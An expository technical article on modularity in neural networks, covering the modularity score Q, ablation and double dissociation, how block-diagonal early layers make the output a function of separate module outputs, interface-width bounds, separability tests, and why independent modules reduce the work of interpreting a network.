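# Modularity in neural networks and the case for independent modules in interpretability

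## What modules are and how they are measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. In a feedforward network, signals travel one way through a stack of layers, each made of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The bottom layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the top layer holds the answer, such as a score for each of the ten digits. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are.

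A network is modular when its units fall into groups, called modules, whose members interact strongly with each other and weakly with units in other groups. The term also applies to a group of weights, or of directions in a layer's activation space, when one treats the group as a single part.

Interest in modules comes largely from interpretability research. Nobody chooses the individual weights of a trained network, and the network comes with no explanation of what its units do. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, define an interpretability method as any process that describes a system's computations in terms people can understand. They want such methods partly because a good test score does not show that the network reached its answers in an acceptable way. The aim is to find out which intermediate quantities the network computes, where it computes them, and how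 later layers use them.

That requires choosing which parts to divide the network into. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that obvious choices such as neurons, parameters and attention heads (a standard component of language models) often fail to match functions. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as a curve or a patch of fur) than it has neurons, so features share neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the task as "carving neural networks at their joints". Modules are one proposal for what the parts should be.

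### The network as a graph

Researchers usually look for modules by treating the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) make every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the outputs, and draw an edge between two neurons in adjacent layers if the weight between them is not zero. The edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight, so weights of −2 and +2 both give an edge of strength 2. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is instead a channel, the whole map of one filter's responses. The strength of an edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the filter slice that connects them.

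This translation discards the biases, the signs of the weights, and usually the direction of the connections. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) notes that most researchers treat the graph as undirected for simplicity, although signals travel one way. Without signs, two strong connections that cancel each other can still appear as two heavy edges. The graph also contains nothing about the data or how the units respond to it. A heavy edge is therefore only a hint that information passes. A missing path is much better evidence that it doesn't, because a pixel cannot affect a unit on any input if no chain of connections leads from the pixel to the unit.

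Structural modularity is a property of this graph: strong connections inside groups of units, weak or no connections between them.

### The modularity score Q

In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman counts a division of a network into groups as good when fewer edges run between the groups than one would expect in a random graph whose nodes have the same degrees (numbers of edges). Simply minimizing the number of edges between groups would not work, because putting all nodes into one group reduces that number to zero without revealing any structure.

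The expected number is easy to derive, and *Community detection in graphs* (2009) does it by cutting every edge in half. A graph with m edges yields 2m half-edges. If one rejoins them at random, a node of degree k and a node of degree k′ will on average share k × k′ / 2m edges. Subtracting this from the actual number, for every pair of nodes in the same group, and dividing by the total gives the modularity score. *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* writes it group by group:

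Q = Σ (e − a²), summed over the groups

Here e is the fraction of all edges that lie inside the group, and a is the fraction of all edge ends that are attached to the group's nodes.

Take two triangles and join a corner of one to a corner of the other. The graph has 7 edges. Each triangle holds 3 of them, so e = 3/7. There are 14 edge ends, and each triangle has 7 of those (two corners with two edges, one corner with three), so a = 1/2 and a² = 1/4. Then

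Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 5/14, or about 0.36.

Treating the whole graph as one group gives a Q of 1 − 1 = 0. Moving the node at one end of the bridge into the other triangle's group gives about 0.12. A program that searches for modules tries many divisions and keeps the one with the highest Q. The calculation is the same for a neural network, but uses the absolute values of the weights instead of edge counts.

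The score of 0.36 can be compared with the maximum possible Q, which is 1 − 1/g for g groups of equal size, or 0.5 for two groups, as *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2024) points out. *Finding community structure in very large networks* offers a rule of thumb that values above about 0.3 indicate real groups. However, according to *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007), a larger graph scores higher than a smaller one with the same type of structure, so Q values can't be compared across graphs. A thorough search will also find some division with positive Q in a random graph, so *When are networks truly modular?* recommends running the same search on a randomised version of the network with the same degrees. Studies of trained networks often shuffle the weights for a similar reason, and several use a related score, the n-cut, instead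 of Q.

A layered network can get a positive Q just because its layers come in order. Few people would call a network modular if it had four layers of equal width, fully connected, with all weights the same. Yet if the bottom two layers form one group and the top two another, each group holds a third of the edges and half of the edge ends, and Q = 2 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6. If the groups are instead the left and right halves of every layer, Q = 2 × (1/4 − 1/4) = 0. Anyone who wants modules that work side by side therefore has to check which units the groups contain.

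### Structure and function

Functional modularity means different parts do different jobs, so damage to one part impairs only one job. Béna and Goodman base their working criteria on those of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who in 1983 described the mind as partly made of modules. Under these criteria, a module carries out a sub-function of a larger function, responds only to certain types of input, can fail without stopping other modules from working, and has restricted access to information outside itself.

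The standard test is ablation, which means switching off part of a network, usually by setting it to zero, to see what fails. Räuker and colleagues reason that if a neuron alone detects dogs, the network should get worse at recognising dogs without it. One ablation proves little about specialisation, because the task that suffers may just be more fragile. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation: ablating part A harms task A but spares task B, and ablating part B does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call this the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience. But Béna and Goodman cite work on brain lesions in which double dissociations from damage to single sites led to wrong conclusions.

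A circuit is the subset of a network's connections that suffices for one behaviour. It can run through several modules, and a module can contain several circuits.

Béna and Goodman tested whether structural modularity guarantees functional modularity, using a case that should have favoured it. They built networks from two modules of 25 neurons each and gave each module its own handwritten digit as input. The modules were recurrent, meaning they ran for several time steps and fed their activity back into themselves. The network had to name one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether both were odd or both even. A modular solution needs little communication, because each module can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit. They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed, which fixes the modularity score at Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

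Even with Q above 0.4, the modules specialised only weakly. Three different measures showed this, and all of them rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. Q measures how much of the wiring crosses between modules, but a small share of the wiring can still carry a lot of information. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 1/9, or about 69 connections in each direction, when one bit would have been enough. Specialisation dropped considerably further when both modules saw both digits, which makes sense because modules with the same input can duplicate each other's work.

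Computations can also be independent without occupying separate groups of neurons. Suppose a network performs two unrelated computations in two separate sets of neurons, and its coordinates are then rotated so that every neuron carries a mixture of both. The computations are as independent as before, but each now occupies a subspace (a set of directions in the joint activity) rather than its own group of neurons. Saha and colleagues found something like this in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared a task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with a task of reporting the stronger of two overlapping stimuli. In networks whose units use tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, ablating the units assigned to each task gave a double-dissociation index of 0.00. Ablating subspaces found by rotation gave 0.37, and using a more flexible linear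 transformation raised this to 0.47. The experiment tested which units or directions carry a task and did not examine the wiring, but a search for groups of neurons, in the weights or anywhere else, could easily miss this kind of separation. Saha and colleagues also distinguish it from superposition, which concerns how features share neurons, not whether one computation can be disrupted while another is spared.

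Functional modularity can appear earlier in training than structural modularity, as Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) found in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*. They trained recurrent networks to hold two independent bits in memory, using regularisers, which are terms added to the training loss that penalise some property of the network. One penalised large weights. Another penalised mutual information between two halves of the network, which is how much the activity of one half reveals about the activity of the other. They computed Q on the correlations between units as well as on the weights. The correlation score averaged 0.30 with the information penalty and −0.02 without it, although all 20 networks in each condition solved the task.

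A unit's function can be defined in more than one way. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) grouped the units of simple feedforward networks once by how they respond to inputs and once by how they affect the output. The two sets of groups had little in common, so a claim that a network "has modules" is incomplete without the method used to find them.

### Where the idea comes from

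Lange and colleagues trace the engineering case for modularity to Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1962 about complex systems made of simpler subsystems. An engineer can analyse and debug such subsystems separately and reuse them for new problems. Biologists have long regarded modularity as a design principle of evolved systems, including brains. A common example is vision, in which one brain pathway processes what an object is and another processes where it is. Rueckl and colleagues in 1989 and Jacobs and colleagues in 1991, among others, tried to reproduce that division in artificial networks. Jacobs is also associated with the mixture of experts. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) describes this as a design in which a gate activates one or a few expert sub-networks for each input.

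Some later networks had separate parts for practical reasons. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had its first two layers split into two branches so that it could train efficiently on two graphics processors. The branches could not communicate until they rejoined after the second layer. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that one branch learned mostly black-and-white edge detectors and the other mostly colour detectors, and that the same division appeared again when people retrained the network. The split divides the units but not the image, so both branches receive the same pixels.

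### The central claim

The case for independent modules concerns networks that also divide the input among their modules. Filan and colleagues made a dataset of images that each show two handwritten digits side by side, where the correct answer is the last digit of their sum. They reasoned that a network would benefit from devoting some neurons to the left half of the image and others to the right, then combining the results.

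In a network that does this, the pixels in each half of the image form a variable group, a set of inputs that the network processes together. In the first layers, a left module and a right module each receive only the pixels from their own half, and no connection runs between them, an arrangement called early separation. Each module then passes certain values, its interface, to the combining layers, which use both sets to produce the answer.

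The claim is that one may then read the left module as computing a function f of the left half alone, the right module as computing a function g of the right half alone, and the combining layers as computing a function h of the two results:

answer = h(f(left half), g(right half))

The right half of the image doesn't affect f, so an analyst can study the left module with the right half blank.

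## What follows when early layers keep groups of inputs apart

The central claim can be proved in a few lines using only the definition of a layer. Let A and B be the two groups of variables, such as the pixels in the left and right halves of an image, and let a and b be their values on a particular image. A's module computes the function g, B's module computes h, and the combining layers compute F.

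### From missing weights to separate functions

A layer's weights form a matrix with one row for each unit and one column for each input. Suppose A and B have two pixels each, and the first layer has four units with these weights:

| | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

This matrix is block-diagonal. One block links A's pixels to units 1 and 2, another links B's pixels to units 3 and 4, and the cross-weights, which would link one group's pixels to the other group's units, are all zero. Unit 1 computes φ(2a₁ − a₂ + c), where φ is the layer's nonlinear function and c is the unit's bias. Neither b₁ nor b₂ appears, so changing B's pixels cannot affect unit 1. The same is true of unit 2, and units 3 and 4 depend only on B's pixels.

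Now add a second layer whose matrix has the same block form. Its A-units take input only from units 1 and 2, which are functions of a alone, so they are functions of a alone too. The step works again for a third layer, and for as many layers as keep the block form. If the first L weight matrices are block-diagonal, then after L layers the A-units hold a list of numbers g(a) and the B-units hold a list of numbers h(b). The combining layers receive these two lists and nothing else, so

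output = F(g(a), h(b)).

This holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data, however the weights were obtained. It requires φ to act on each unit separately. Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, rescales each unit by the mean and spread of its whole layer, so if the layer contains B-units, the A-units depend on b even when every cross-weight is zero. A skip connection copies the values of an early layer to a later one. It is harmless inside a module, but one that runs from the pixels to the combining layers makes the raw pixels part of the interface.

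Ordinary image classifiers have a version of this property, although nobody designed them to have modules. In a convolutional layer with 3×3 filters and a stride of 1 (the filter moves one pixel at a time), each unit takes input from a 3×3 square of the layer below. A second-layer unit therefore takes input from nine first-layer units, which together cover 5×5 pixels, and a third-layer unit covers 7×7. Each layer adds one pixel on every side, so a unit in layer n covers a patch 2n + 1 pixels wide. In a 28×28 image, a third-layer unit depends on at most 49 of the 784 pixels, and two such units share no pixels if they are at least seven columns apart.

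The patches overlap, however, so the image does not fall neatly into two groups. Suppose one cuts the 28 columns down the middle, in a network that keeps every layer as wide as the image. The third-layer units in columns 1 to 11 depend only on the left half and those in columns 18 to 28 only on the right half, but the six columns in between depend on both. Early convolutional layers therefore give many small local functions and not one function per half:

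output = F(g(patch 1), g(patch 2), g(patch 3), …)

The same g appears throughout because a convolutional layer uses the same filters at every position. A single unit could first depend on the full width of the image at the fourteenth layer, or earlier if the network used larger strides or pooled neighbouring units.

### When the claim is empty

The conditions so far do not limit F. We can start with a network that computes any function of the whole image and add L block-diagonal layers in front that pass every pixel on unchanged. The enlarged network has perfect early separation, with g(a) = a and h(b) = b, and F is the original network. An analyst who studied the left module would learn only that it copies the left half of the image.

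The formula is informative in two cases. If the interface is narrow, g has to discard or compress most of a, so it is useful to know what it keeps. If F is simple, for example a sum, then any complicated processing of a has to happen inside g.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) tests whether trained networks end up in the empty case, where the modules only copy their inputs and the later layers do all the work. The networks had to compute four unrelated functions, each of a single number. Each input went into its own module, and three fully connected layers followed. The empty case was possible because a single number can pass through any interface. With modules one layer deep, the later layers did part of the work. With modules of two or more layers, the module outputs usually matched the target functions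 up to a scale factor and a constant, and adding more fully connected layers did not change this. Qian and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the result. It is encouraging, but the networks were small and the task consisted of separate functions from the start.

### Counting the messages an interface must carry

When inputs take finitely many values, we can work out exactly how narrow the interface can be. To do this, we write the function as a table with a row for each value of a and a column for each value of b. The two tables below are for images with two black-and-white pixels on each side, where 1 means a lit pixel. One function returns whether both sides contain an object (at least one lit pixel), and the other returns whether the two sides are equal. Each entry lists the outputs for the right halves 00, 01, 10 and 11, in that order.

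| Left half | Object on both sides? | Halves equal? |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 01 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 10 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 11 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 |

If g produces the same interface values for two left halves a and a′, then F receives the same numbers from A's module in both cases. The answers therefore agree for every b, so a and a′ have identical rows. This means that left halves with different rows must produce different interface values, so g must have at least as many different outputs as the table has distinct rows. That many is also enough, because we can number the distinct rows and let g output the number of a's row.

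Magniez and Bost (2012), in *Algorithmes de streaming*, give this argument for two people, Alice and Bob. Alice knows x, Bob knows y, and Alice sends one message from which Bob has to work out f(x, y). If the table has r distinct rows, her message needs log₂ r bits, rounded up. In a network, B's module also has to send a message, and its minimum length depends on the number of distinct columns in the same way. Both modules can reach their minimum at once, since a row number and a column number together identify one cell of the table.

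With four pixels in each half, there are 16 possible left halves. The object question still has only two distinct rows, one for the blank left half and one for the other 15, so a single bit is enough. The left module can be an object detector, and F is the logical AND of two bits. The equality question has 16 distinct rows and needs 4 bits, enough to specify the left half completely. Early separation is possible in both cases, but an analyst learns nothing from it in the equality case, because g can only relabel its input.

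The previous section's task, giving the last digit of the sum of two handwritten digits, is much closer to the object question. All images of a 3 have the same row, and the ten digits have ten different rows, so ten messages are enough, however many pixels the image has. The numbering of the rows is arbitrary, so a left module that outputs 7 for every image of a 3 works just as well if F is adjusted to match. An analyst therefore can't assume the interface uses the labels a person would choose.

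Digital circuit designers have used the same count for decades to decide when they can split a large circuit into smaller ones. *Functional Decomposition* (2003), a set of lecture slides adapted from A. Mishchenko, traces the method to Ashenhurst in 1959 and Curtis in 1962. By Curtis's theorem, if each column of the table corresponds to one value of the chosen group, then k one-bit functions of the group can replace it exactly when the table has at most 2ᵏ distinct columns. The slides give an example function of four bits a, b, c and d, which outputs "not c" if a and b are equal, and otherwise outputs 1 exactly when c and d are equal. The pair (a, b) has four possible values but only two distinct columns, so one bit for whether a equals b can replace the pair.

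In a neural network, a single unit can take many values, so the number of units at the interface is not its width in this sense. For example, one unit that outputs a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄ passes on all four pixels, although F needs extra computation to recover them. The bound also applies only if the network must answer correctly on every input. A network that always answers "different" gets the equality question right for 240 of the 256 possible pairs of halves without any interface.

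Magniez and Bost describe a less trivial shortcut. Alice and Bob share a random selection of pixel positions. Alice sends Bob one bit to indicate whether an odd number of her selected pixels are lit, and Bob compares it with the same bit for his half. The bits always match if the halves are equal, but they also match half the time if the halves differ. Each additional random selection halves the error, so ten bits would compare halves of a million pixels each with an error rate of about one in a thousand. A narrow interface in a network that is only approximately right therefore does not prove that the task itself needs little communication.

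### Separable functions in mixed networks

Early separation guarantees that the function has the form F(g(a), h(b)). The reverse is false, because a network can compute two completely separate functions while its hidden units mix the inputs. Let a and b be single numbers, and let two hidden units, with no nonlinearity, compute

u = a + b and v = a − b.

The output layer then computes (u + v)/2 = a and (u − v)/2 = b. The function is fully separable, since each output depends on only one input, yet every possible connection exists and both hidden units combine both inputs. A ReLU (the function that turns negative numbers into zero) does not prevent this. If a and b lie between 0 and 1, adding a bias of 1 to v keeps it from going negative, and the output layer can then subtract the 1.

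The first layer can mix the inputs with any invertible matrix, not just a sum and a difference, as long as the next layer applies the inverse. Almost every square matrix is invertible, but block-diagonal ones are rare. Qian and colleagues likewise note that their four-function task has many more solutions that mix the inputs and later unmix them than solutions that keep them apart. Later experiments on tasks with known parts confirm that training often ends in mixed solutions.

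As with the rotated computations described earlier, inspecting the weights or ablating single units would not reveal the separation here. Setting v to zero, for example, changes both outputs to (a + b)/2. Mixing also spreads errors. If noise adds a small error ε to v, both outputs are off by ε/2, whereas in a separated network an error in one module would not affect the other output.

### Weak cross-connections

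Trained networks rarely have cross-weights of exactly zero. A natural approach is to delete the small ones and treat the network as separated, and we can bound the resulting error. We write the first weight matrix as D + E, where D holds the weights inside the blocks and E holds the cross-weights. For input x and biases c, the original output is G(Dx + Ex + c), where G is everything the network does after applying the first layer's weights and biases. Without the cross-weights, the output is G(Dx + c).

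Suppose that moving the input of G by some distance moves its output by at most K times that distance. Such a K is a Lipschitz constant of G. The two inputs to G differ by Ex, and the length of Ex is at most ‖E‖ × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x and ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector. So

change in output ≤ K × ‖E‖ × ‖x‖.

In a ReLU network, K can be the product of the stretching factors of all the later weight matrices, because a ReLU never increases distances. Suppose three later layers each at most double distances, so K = 8, and let ‖E‖ = 0.01 and ‖x‖ = 9. The list of output scores moves by at most 0.72, and the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2 times that, or about 1.02. If the winning class leads by more than 1.02, deleting the cross-weights can't change the answer, so the separated reading is accurate enough to explain the classification of that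 image.

Small individual weights do not guarantee a small ‖E‖. A block of cross-weights from 100 inputs to 100 units, each equal to 0.01, has a stretching factor of 1, because the effects add up when all the inputs have the same sign. If the weights have random signs, the factor is only about 0.2. A single cross-weight of 3 among thousands of connections hardly affects the modularity score Q, but it makes ‖E‖ at least 3.

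If several early layers have cross-weights, one can delete them layer by layer from the bottom and add up the bounds. Each layer contributes its own ‖E‖, times the length of the activity that enters it once the cross-weights below are deleted, times the K of the layers above. The total grows quickly with depth. If twenty later layers each double distances, K is about a million, and the bound still holds but is too loose to be useful. In practice, a researcher would then delete the weights and measure the change on real inputs. The change is usually far below the worst case, but the measurement gives no guarantee for other inputs.

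### Tests on the function itself

Mixed weights can make a separable function hard to recognize, so tests that need only the network's outputs are useful. These tests vary the inputs and check how the effects of a and b combine.

The simplest combination is a sum, f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b). Here the effect of changing a is the same whatever b is, so the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂aᵢ∂bⱼ is zero for every variable aᵢ in A and bⱼ in B. There is also a version without derivatives. Pick two values a and a′ and two values b and b′, and evaluate f at the four combinations. If f is a sum, then

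f(a, b) + f(a′, b′) = f(a, b′) + f(a′, b).

*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses this four-corner check in a program that searches for the formula behind a table of numbers. The program first trains a neural network to fit the table. It then tests the network to find how the unknown formula splits into parts with fewer variables, and solves each part separately. A similar check detects products by predicting the value at the fourth corner, multiplying two of the other three values and dividing by the third.

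Udrescu and colleagues warn that tests based on second derivatives need smooth activation functions. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and it passes the mixed-derivative test at those points no matter what it computes. For example, the mixed derivative of max(0, a + b) is zero except along the line a + b = 0. But at the corners where a and b are 1 or −1, the two sides of the equation above are 2 and 0, so the four-corner check detects the dependence.

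A sum is a strong requirement, and many functions with a narrow interface fail it. Suppose A's module passes on one number, so that f(a, b) = F(g(a), b). The chain rule gives

∂f/∂a₁ = F′ × ∂g/∂a₁ and ∂f/∂a₂ = F′ × ∂g/∂a₂,

where F′ is the derivative of F with respect to the number it receives from A. F′ may depend on b, but it cancels in the ratio of the two derivatives, and what is left depends on a alone. Three functions show how this differs from the test for a sum:

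| Function | Mixed derivative in a₁ and b | Ratio of derivatives in a₁ and a₂ | One number from A enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a₁a₂) + b | 0 | a₂/a₁ | Yes |
| (a₁a₂)b | a₂ | a₂/a₁ | Yes |
| a₁b + a₂ | 1 | b | No |

The left module can compute a₁a₂ in both (a₁a₂) + b and (a₁a₂)b, and only the combining step differs. Someone who relied on the mixed derivative would reject (a₁a₂)b, although its parts are as independent as those of the sum. By contrast, each pair (a₁, a₂) in a₁b + a₂ gives a different straight line as b varies, so no two pairs have the same row in the table and the interface has to pass on both numbers.

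Economists call the ratio property weak separability when they study shoppers' preferences. If it holds for food, the number of apples a person would give up for one pear does not depend on how much petrol they have. *Homotheticity and Separability*, a chapter of microeconomics notes, credits the first results to work including Sono (1943) and Leontief's *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships* (1947). It states the converse as Leontief's theorem. If f has continuous second derivatives, rises with every variable, and has ratios inside A that do not depend on anything outside A, then near each point f equals F(g(a), b) for some g whose output is a single number. The theorem is local, so the functions g from different regions may not join into one g for all inputs. Its conditions are also hard for networks to meet, since a brighter pixel can raise a score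 in one image and lower it in another, and the ratio is undefined wherever its denominator is zero.

Udrescu and colleagues avoid the division by comparing directions. They hold a fixed, take b from many other data points, and compute the gradient of f with respect to a (the derivatives ∂f/∂a₁, ∂f/∂a₂ and so on) for each b. If A passes on only one number, these gradients all lie along the same line. The program scales each gradient to length 1, measures how far the gradients spread from their best common line, and favours the group of variables with the smallest typical spread. This doesn't require guessing g, so the program can postpone the slow search for a formula until there is evidence that one exists.

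In a test on a dozen new formulas built from separable parts, with a limit of two hours each, the program solved them all. Its predecessor, which could detect only simpler kinds of structure, solved five. The formulas had only a few variables, and the program considered groups of at most three, because the number of possible groups doubles with each added variable. An image has far too many pixels to try every grouping, but testing one proposed grouping, such as the left half against the right half, is still feasible.

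The direction test can be extended to wider interfaces, as Udrescu and colleagues suggest but do not carry out. If A's module passes on k numbers, the output's gradient with respect to a is a weighted sum of the gradients of those k numbers. At a fixed a, the weights change with b but the k gradients do not, so the output's gradients all lie in a space of at most k dimensions. If F and g are smooth, finding gradients at that a that span ten dimensions would prove that the interface needs at least ten numbers. This is the continuous counterpart of counting rows. For a₁b + a₂, the gradient is (b, 1), so any two different values of b give gradients that span two dimensions.

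### Correlated inputs and the choice of coordinates

A module that receives nothing from B can still carry information about b. If the left half of a photograph shows part of a car, the right half is likely to show the rest, so a researcher could probably predict from the left module's activity whether there is a wheel on the right. The derivation still holds, because it concerns what happens when b changes and a stays the same. A researcher can therefore test for leakage by swapping in the right half of a different image and checking whether the left module's activity changes. A correlation between that activity and b is not enough to tell whether there is leakage.

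When inputs are correlated, the modules can also learn different functions that fit the same data. Qian and colleagues trained networks with one module for x₁ and another for x₂ on a bell-shaped function of x₁² + x₂², using only points where x₁ and x₂ had the same sign. In most networks, each module computed the square of its input, up to a scale factor and a constant, and the network was also accurate on opposite-sign points, which were absent from training. In about two or three runs out of 20, a module instead computed something like the square with the sign of the input attached, and the combining part took the absolute value of the sum. This gives x₁² + x₂² again for inputs of the same sign, but for opposite signs the squares partly cancel and the answer is wrong. Both solutions have the form F(g(x₁), h(x₂)) and fit the training data, so the wiring does not determine which one an analyst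 will find.

The tests on functions have a related problem, because they require combinations of a and b that may never occur in real data, such as the left half of a car beside the right half of a cat. A network's output on such inputs can be arbitrary, so it may fail a test even if its outputs on natural images are separable.

Finally, whether a network has cross-weights depends on the coordinates used to describe its input. A stereo recording can be described by its left and right channels or by their sum and difference. If a network receives the two channels and processes their sum in one module and their difference in another, both channels connect to both modules, so the first layer does not separate the left channel from the right. Rewriting the input as sum and difference makes the first weight matrix block-diagonal without changing what the network computes.

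Qian and colleagues built a similar case by rotating two of four inputs by 45 degrees before applying the four target functions. They trained the networks with a penalty that favours modular weights. The first layer had three clusters, because the two rotated inputs shared one, and the later layers had four. The network mixed the two inputs once, to recover the coordinates in which the task is separable, and kept all four parts separate after that. A search that required separation from the first layer would have found three modules in this four-part task.

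The right coordinates are harder to guess inside a network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) say that the quantities of interest are typically distributed over overlapping sets of neurons. They translate the neurons' activity into new variables, change one of them, and translate back. This makes it possible to test whether parts are separate even when they share every neuron, as with the rotated subspaces described earlier.

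Changing coordinates between hidden layers raises a problem that does not arise at the input. The derivation relied on the nonlinearity acting on each coordinate separately, but it acts on each neuron, and after a rotation the neurons are no longer the coordinates. Suppose two neurons hold p = u + v and q = u − v, where u depends only on a and v only on b, so half the sum of p and q is u. A ReLU changes the two values to max(0, u + v) and max(0, u − v). With u = 1, half their sum is now 1 when v = 0 but 1.5 when v = 2, so the coordinate that held u also depends on b. Block-diagonal weights in the rotated coordinates would not prevent this. Showing that two hidden subspaces stay independent through several layers therefore requires checking each nonlinearity as well as the weights.

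## Why independent parts are cheaper to understand

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute exactly what it does with any input. Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers therefore already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, but that these facts are not enough for people to understand the principles behind its behaviour. The case for modules is largely that a person has fewer facts to go through if the parts of a network work independently.

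### Counting the cases

An image with eight black-and-white pixels has 2⁸ = 256 possible values, so a complete table of a network's answers has 256 rows. Suppose the network's early layers process the left four pixels and the right four in separate modules, and the task is to detect whether both halves contain an object. As the previous section showed, each module only needs to pass on one bit. Each module's table has 16 rows, and the table for the layers that combine their outputs has 4, one for each pair of bits, so the reader has to check 36 rows instead of 256.

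If the task is to detect whether the two halves are equal, each module has to pass on all four of its pixels. The combining table then has 16 × 16 = 256 rows and the total is 288, so the split saves nothing. The whole problem has moved into the combining layers, and the reader has two extra tables to check. Other tasks fall between these two:

| Bits from each module | Rows for the two modules | Rows for the combining layers | Total |
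|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 3 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| 4 | 32 | 256 | 288 |

For k modules that each receive m binary inputs and send one of q different messages, the counts are

rows without modules = 2ᵏᵐ

rows with modules = k × 2ᵐ + qᵏ.

An extra module adds 2ᵐ rows to the first term but multiplies the second term by q. If eight modules each read eight pixels and each output one bit, the total is 8 × 256 + 256 = 2,304 rows, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for the undivided image. If each module passes on its full input, q = 2ᵐ and the second term alone is as large as the undivided table.

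With many modules, the combining table can become unmanageable even if each module sends a single bit. It helps if the network combines the messages in stages. For example, to detect whether an odd number of 64 pixels are lit, a network can combine the pixels in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This works only because a single bit is enough at every stage. It takes 63 steps with a four-row table each, or 252 rows in all.

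The reduction in rows also depends on which inputs are grouped together. For the equality task, we could pair each left pixel with the right pixel in the same position. Each of four small modules then outputs whether its two pixels match, and the combining layers compute whether all four pairs do. That takes 4 × 4 + 16 = 32 rows instead of 288. The same grouping works badly for the object task, because each pair has to pass on both of its pixels, which brings the total to 4 × 4 + 256 = 272 rows. Neither function is simply modular or non-modular, since the number of rows we have to read depends on the grouping.

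Row counts are a limited measure of understanding for two reasons. First, they assume that the reader cannot use patterns in the table, but "the halves are equal" is a short description however many rows the table has. Second, they assume that a module's output takes exactly one value per message. In a trained network, the left module might output 0 for a blank half and fifteen slightly different numbers between 0.8 and 1.3 for the other halves. If the right module does the same, the combining layers again receive 256 different pairs.

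The reader can treat the fifteen numbers as one message only after checking that the combining layers treat them alike. If the combining layers' output rises with both inputs, the reader only needs to check that the answer is "yes" for the pair (0.8, 0.8) and "no" for (0, 1.3) and (1.3, 0), because these three answers determine the rest. Without this or a similar regularity, the reader has to check every pair.

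### Why linear regions multiply

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) gives a different argument that modular networks are simpler, which applies to networks with ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary in the input space and a linear function of its input on the other. The boundaries of all the units divide the input space into regions. Inside a region no unit switches on or off, so the network is a single linear function there. One way to understand the network would be to read off the linear function for every region, which would take less work if there were fewer regions.

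A layer of n units has at most 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Multiplying these numbers over all layers gives an upper limit on the number of regions in the network. Golechha and colleagues claim that if a layer's weights split into modules, one should add the modules' numbers instead of multiplying them. For a first layer with two modules of two units each, adding gives 2² + 2² = 8 combinations, while an ordinary layer of four units allows 2⁴ = 16. They conclude that a modular network has substantially fewer regions and computes a simpler set of functions, though it can express less.

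The region counts of independent modules multiply, so adding them is a mistake. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, prove that the regions of a layer are the intersections of the regions of its units. If two modules have separate inputs, each region of one module intersects each region of the other. For example, if the left module receives a single number a and its two units switch on at a = 1 and a = 2, they cut the number line into three regions. If the right module does the same with a number b, two vertical and two horizontal lines cut the plane of pairs (a, b) into nine regions. Adding would allow at most eight, because the two units in each module have four on/off combinations.

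But a reader does not need nine separate formulas. Suppose the left module outputs

g(a) = max(0, a − 1) − max(0, a − 2),

which is 0 up to a = 1, then a − 1, and then 1 from a = 2 onwards. The right module computes the same function of b, and the network adds the two outputs. In the middle rectangle the network computes a + b − 2, and in the rectangle to its right it computes b. Each of the nine formulas is the sum of one of three left formulas and one of three right formulas, so the reader needs only six. Ten such modules would make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 regions, but the reader would still need only 30 formulas.

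Splitting a layer into modules can lower the maximum number of regions, though often not by much. According to Pascanu and colleagues, m lines divide a plane into at most m(m − 1)/2 + m + 1 regions. Four lines therefore make at most 11 regions, compared with 9 for the two modules above. With twenty units, the maximum is 211 for an unrestricted layer and 11 × 11 = 121 for two equal modules with one input each.

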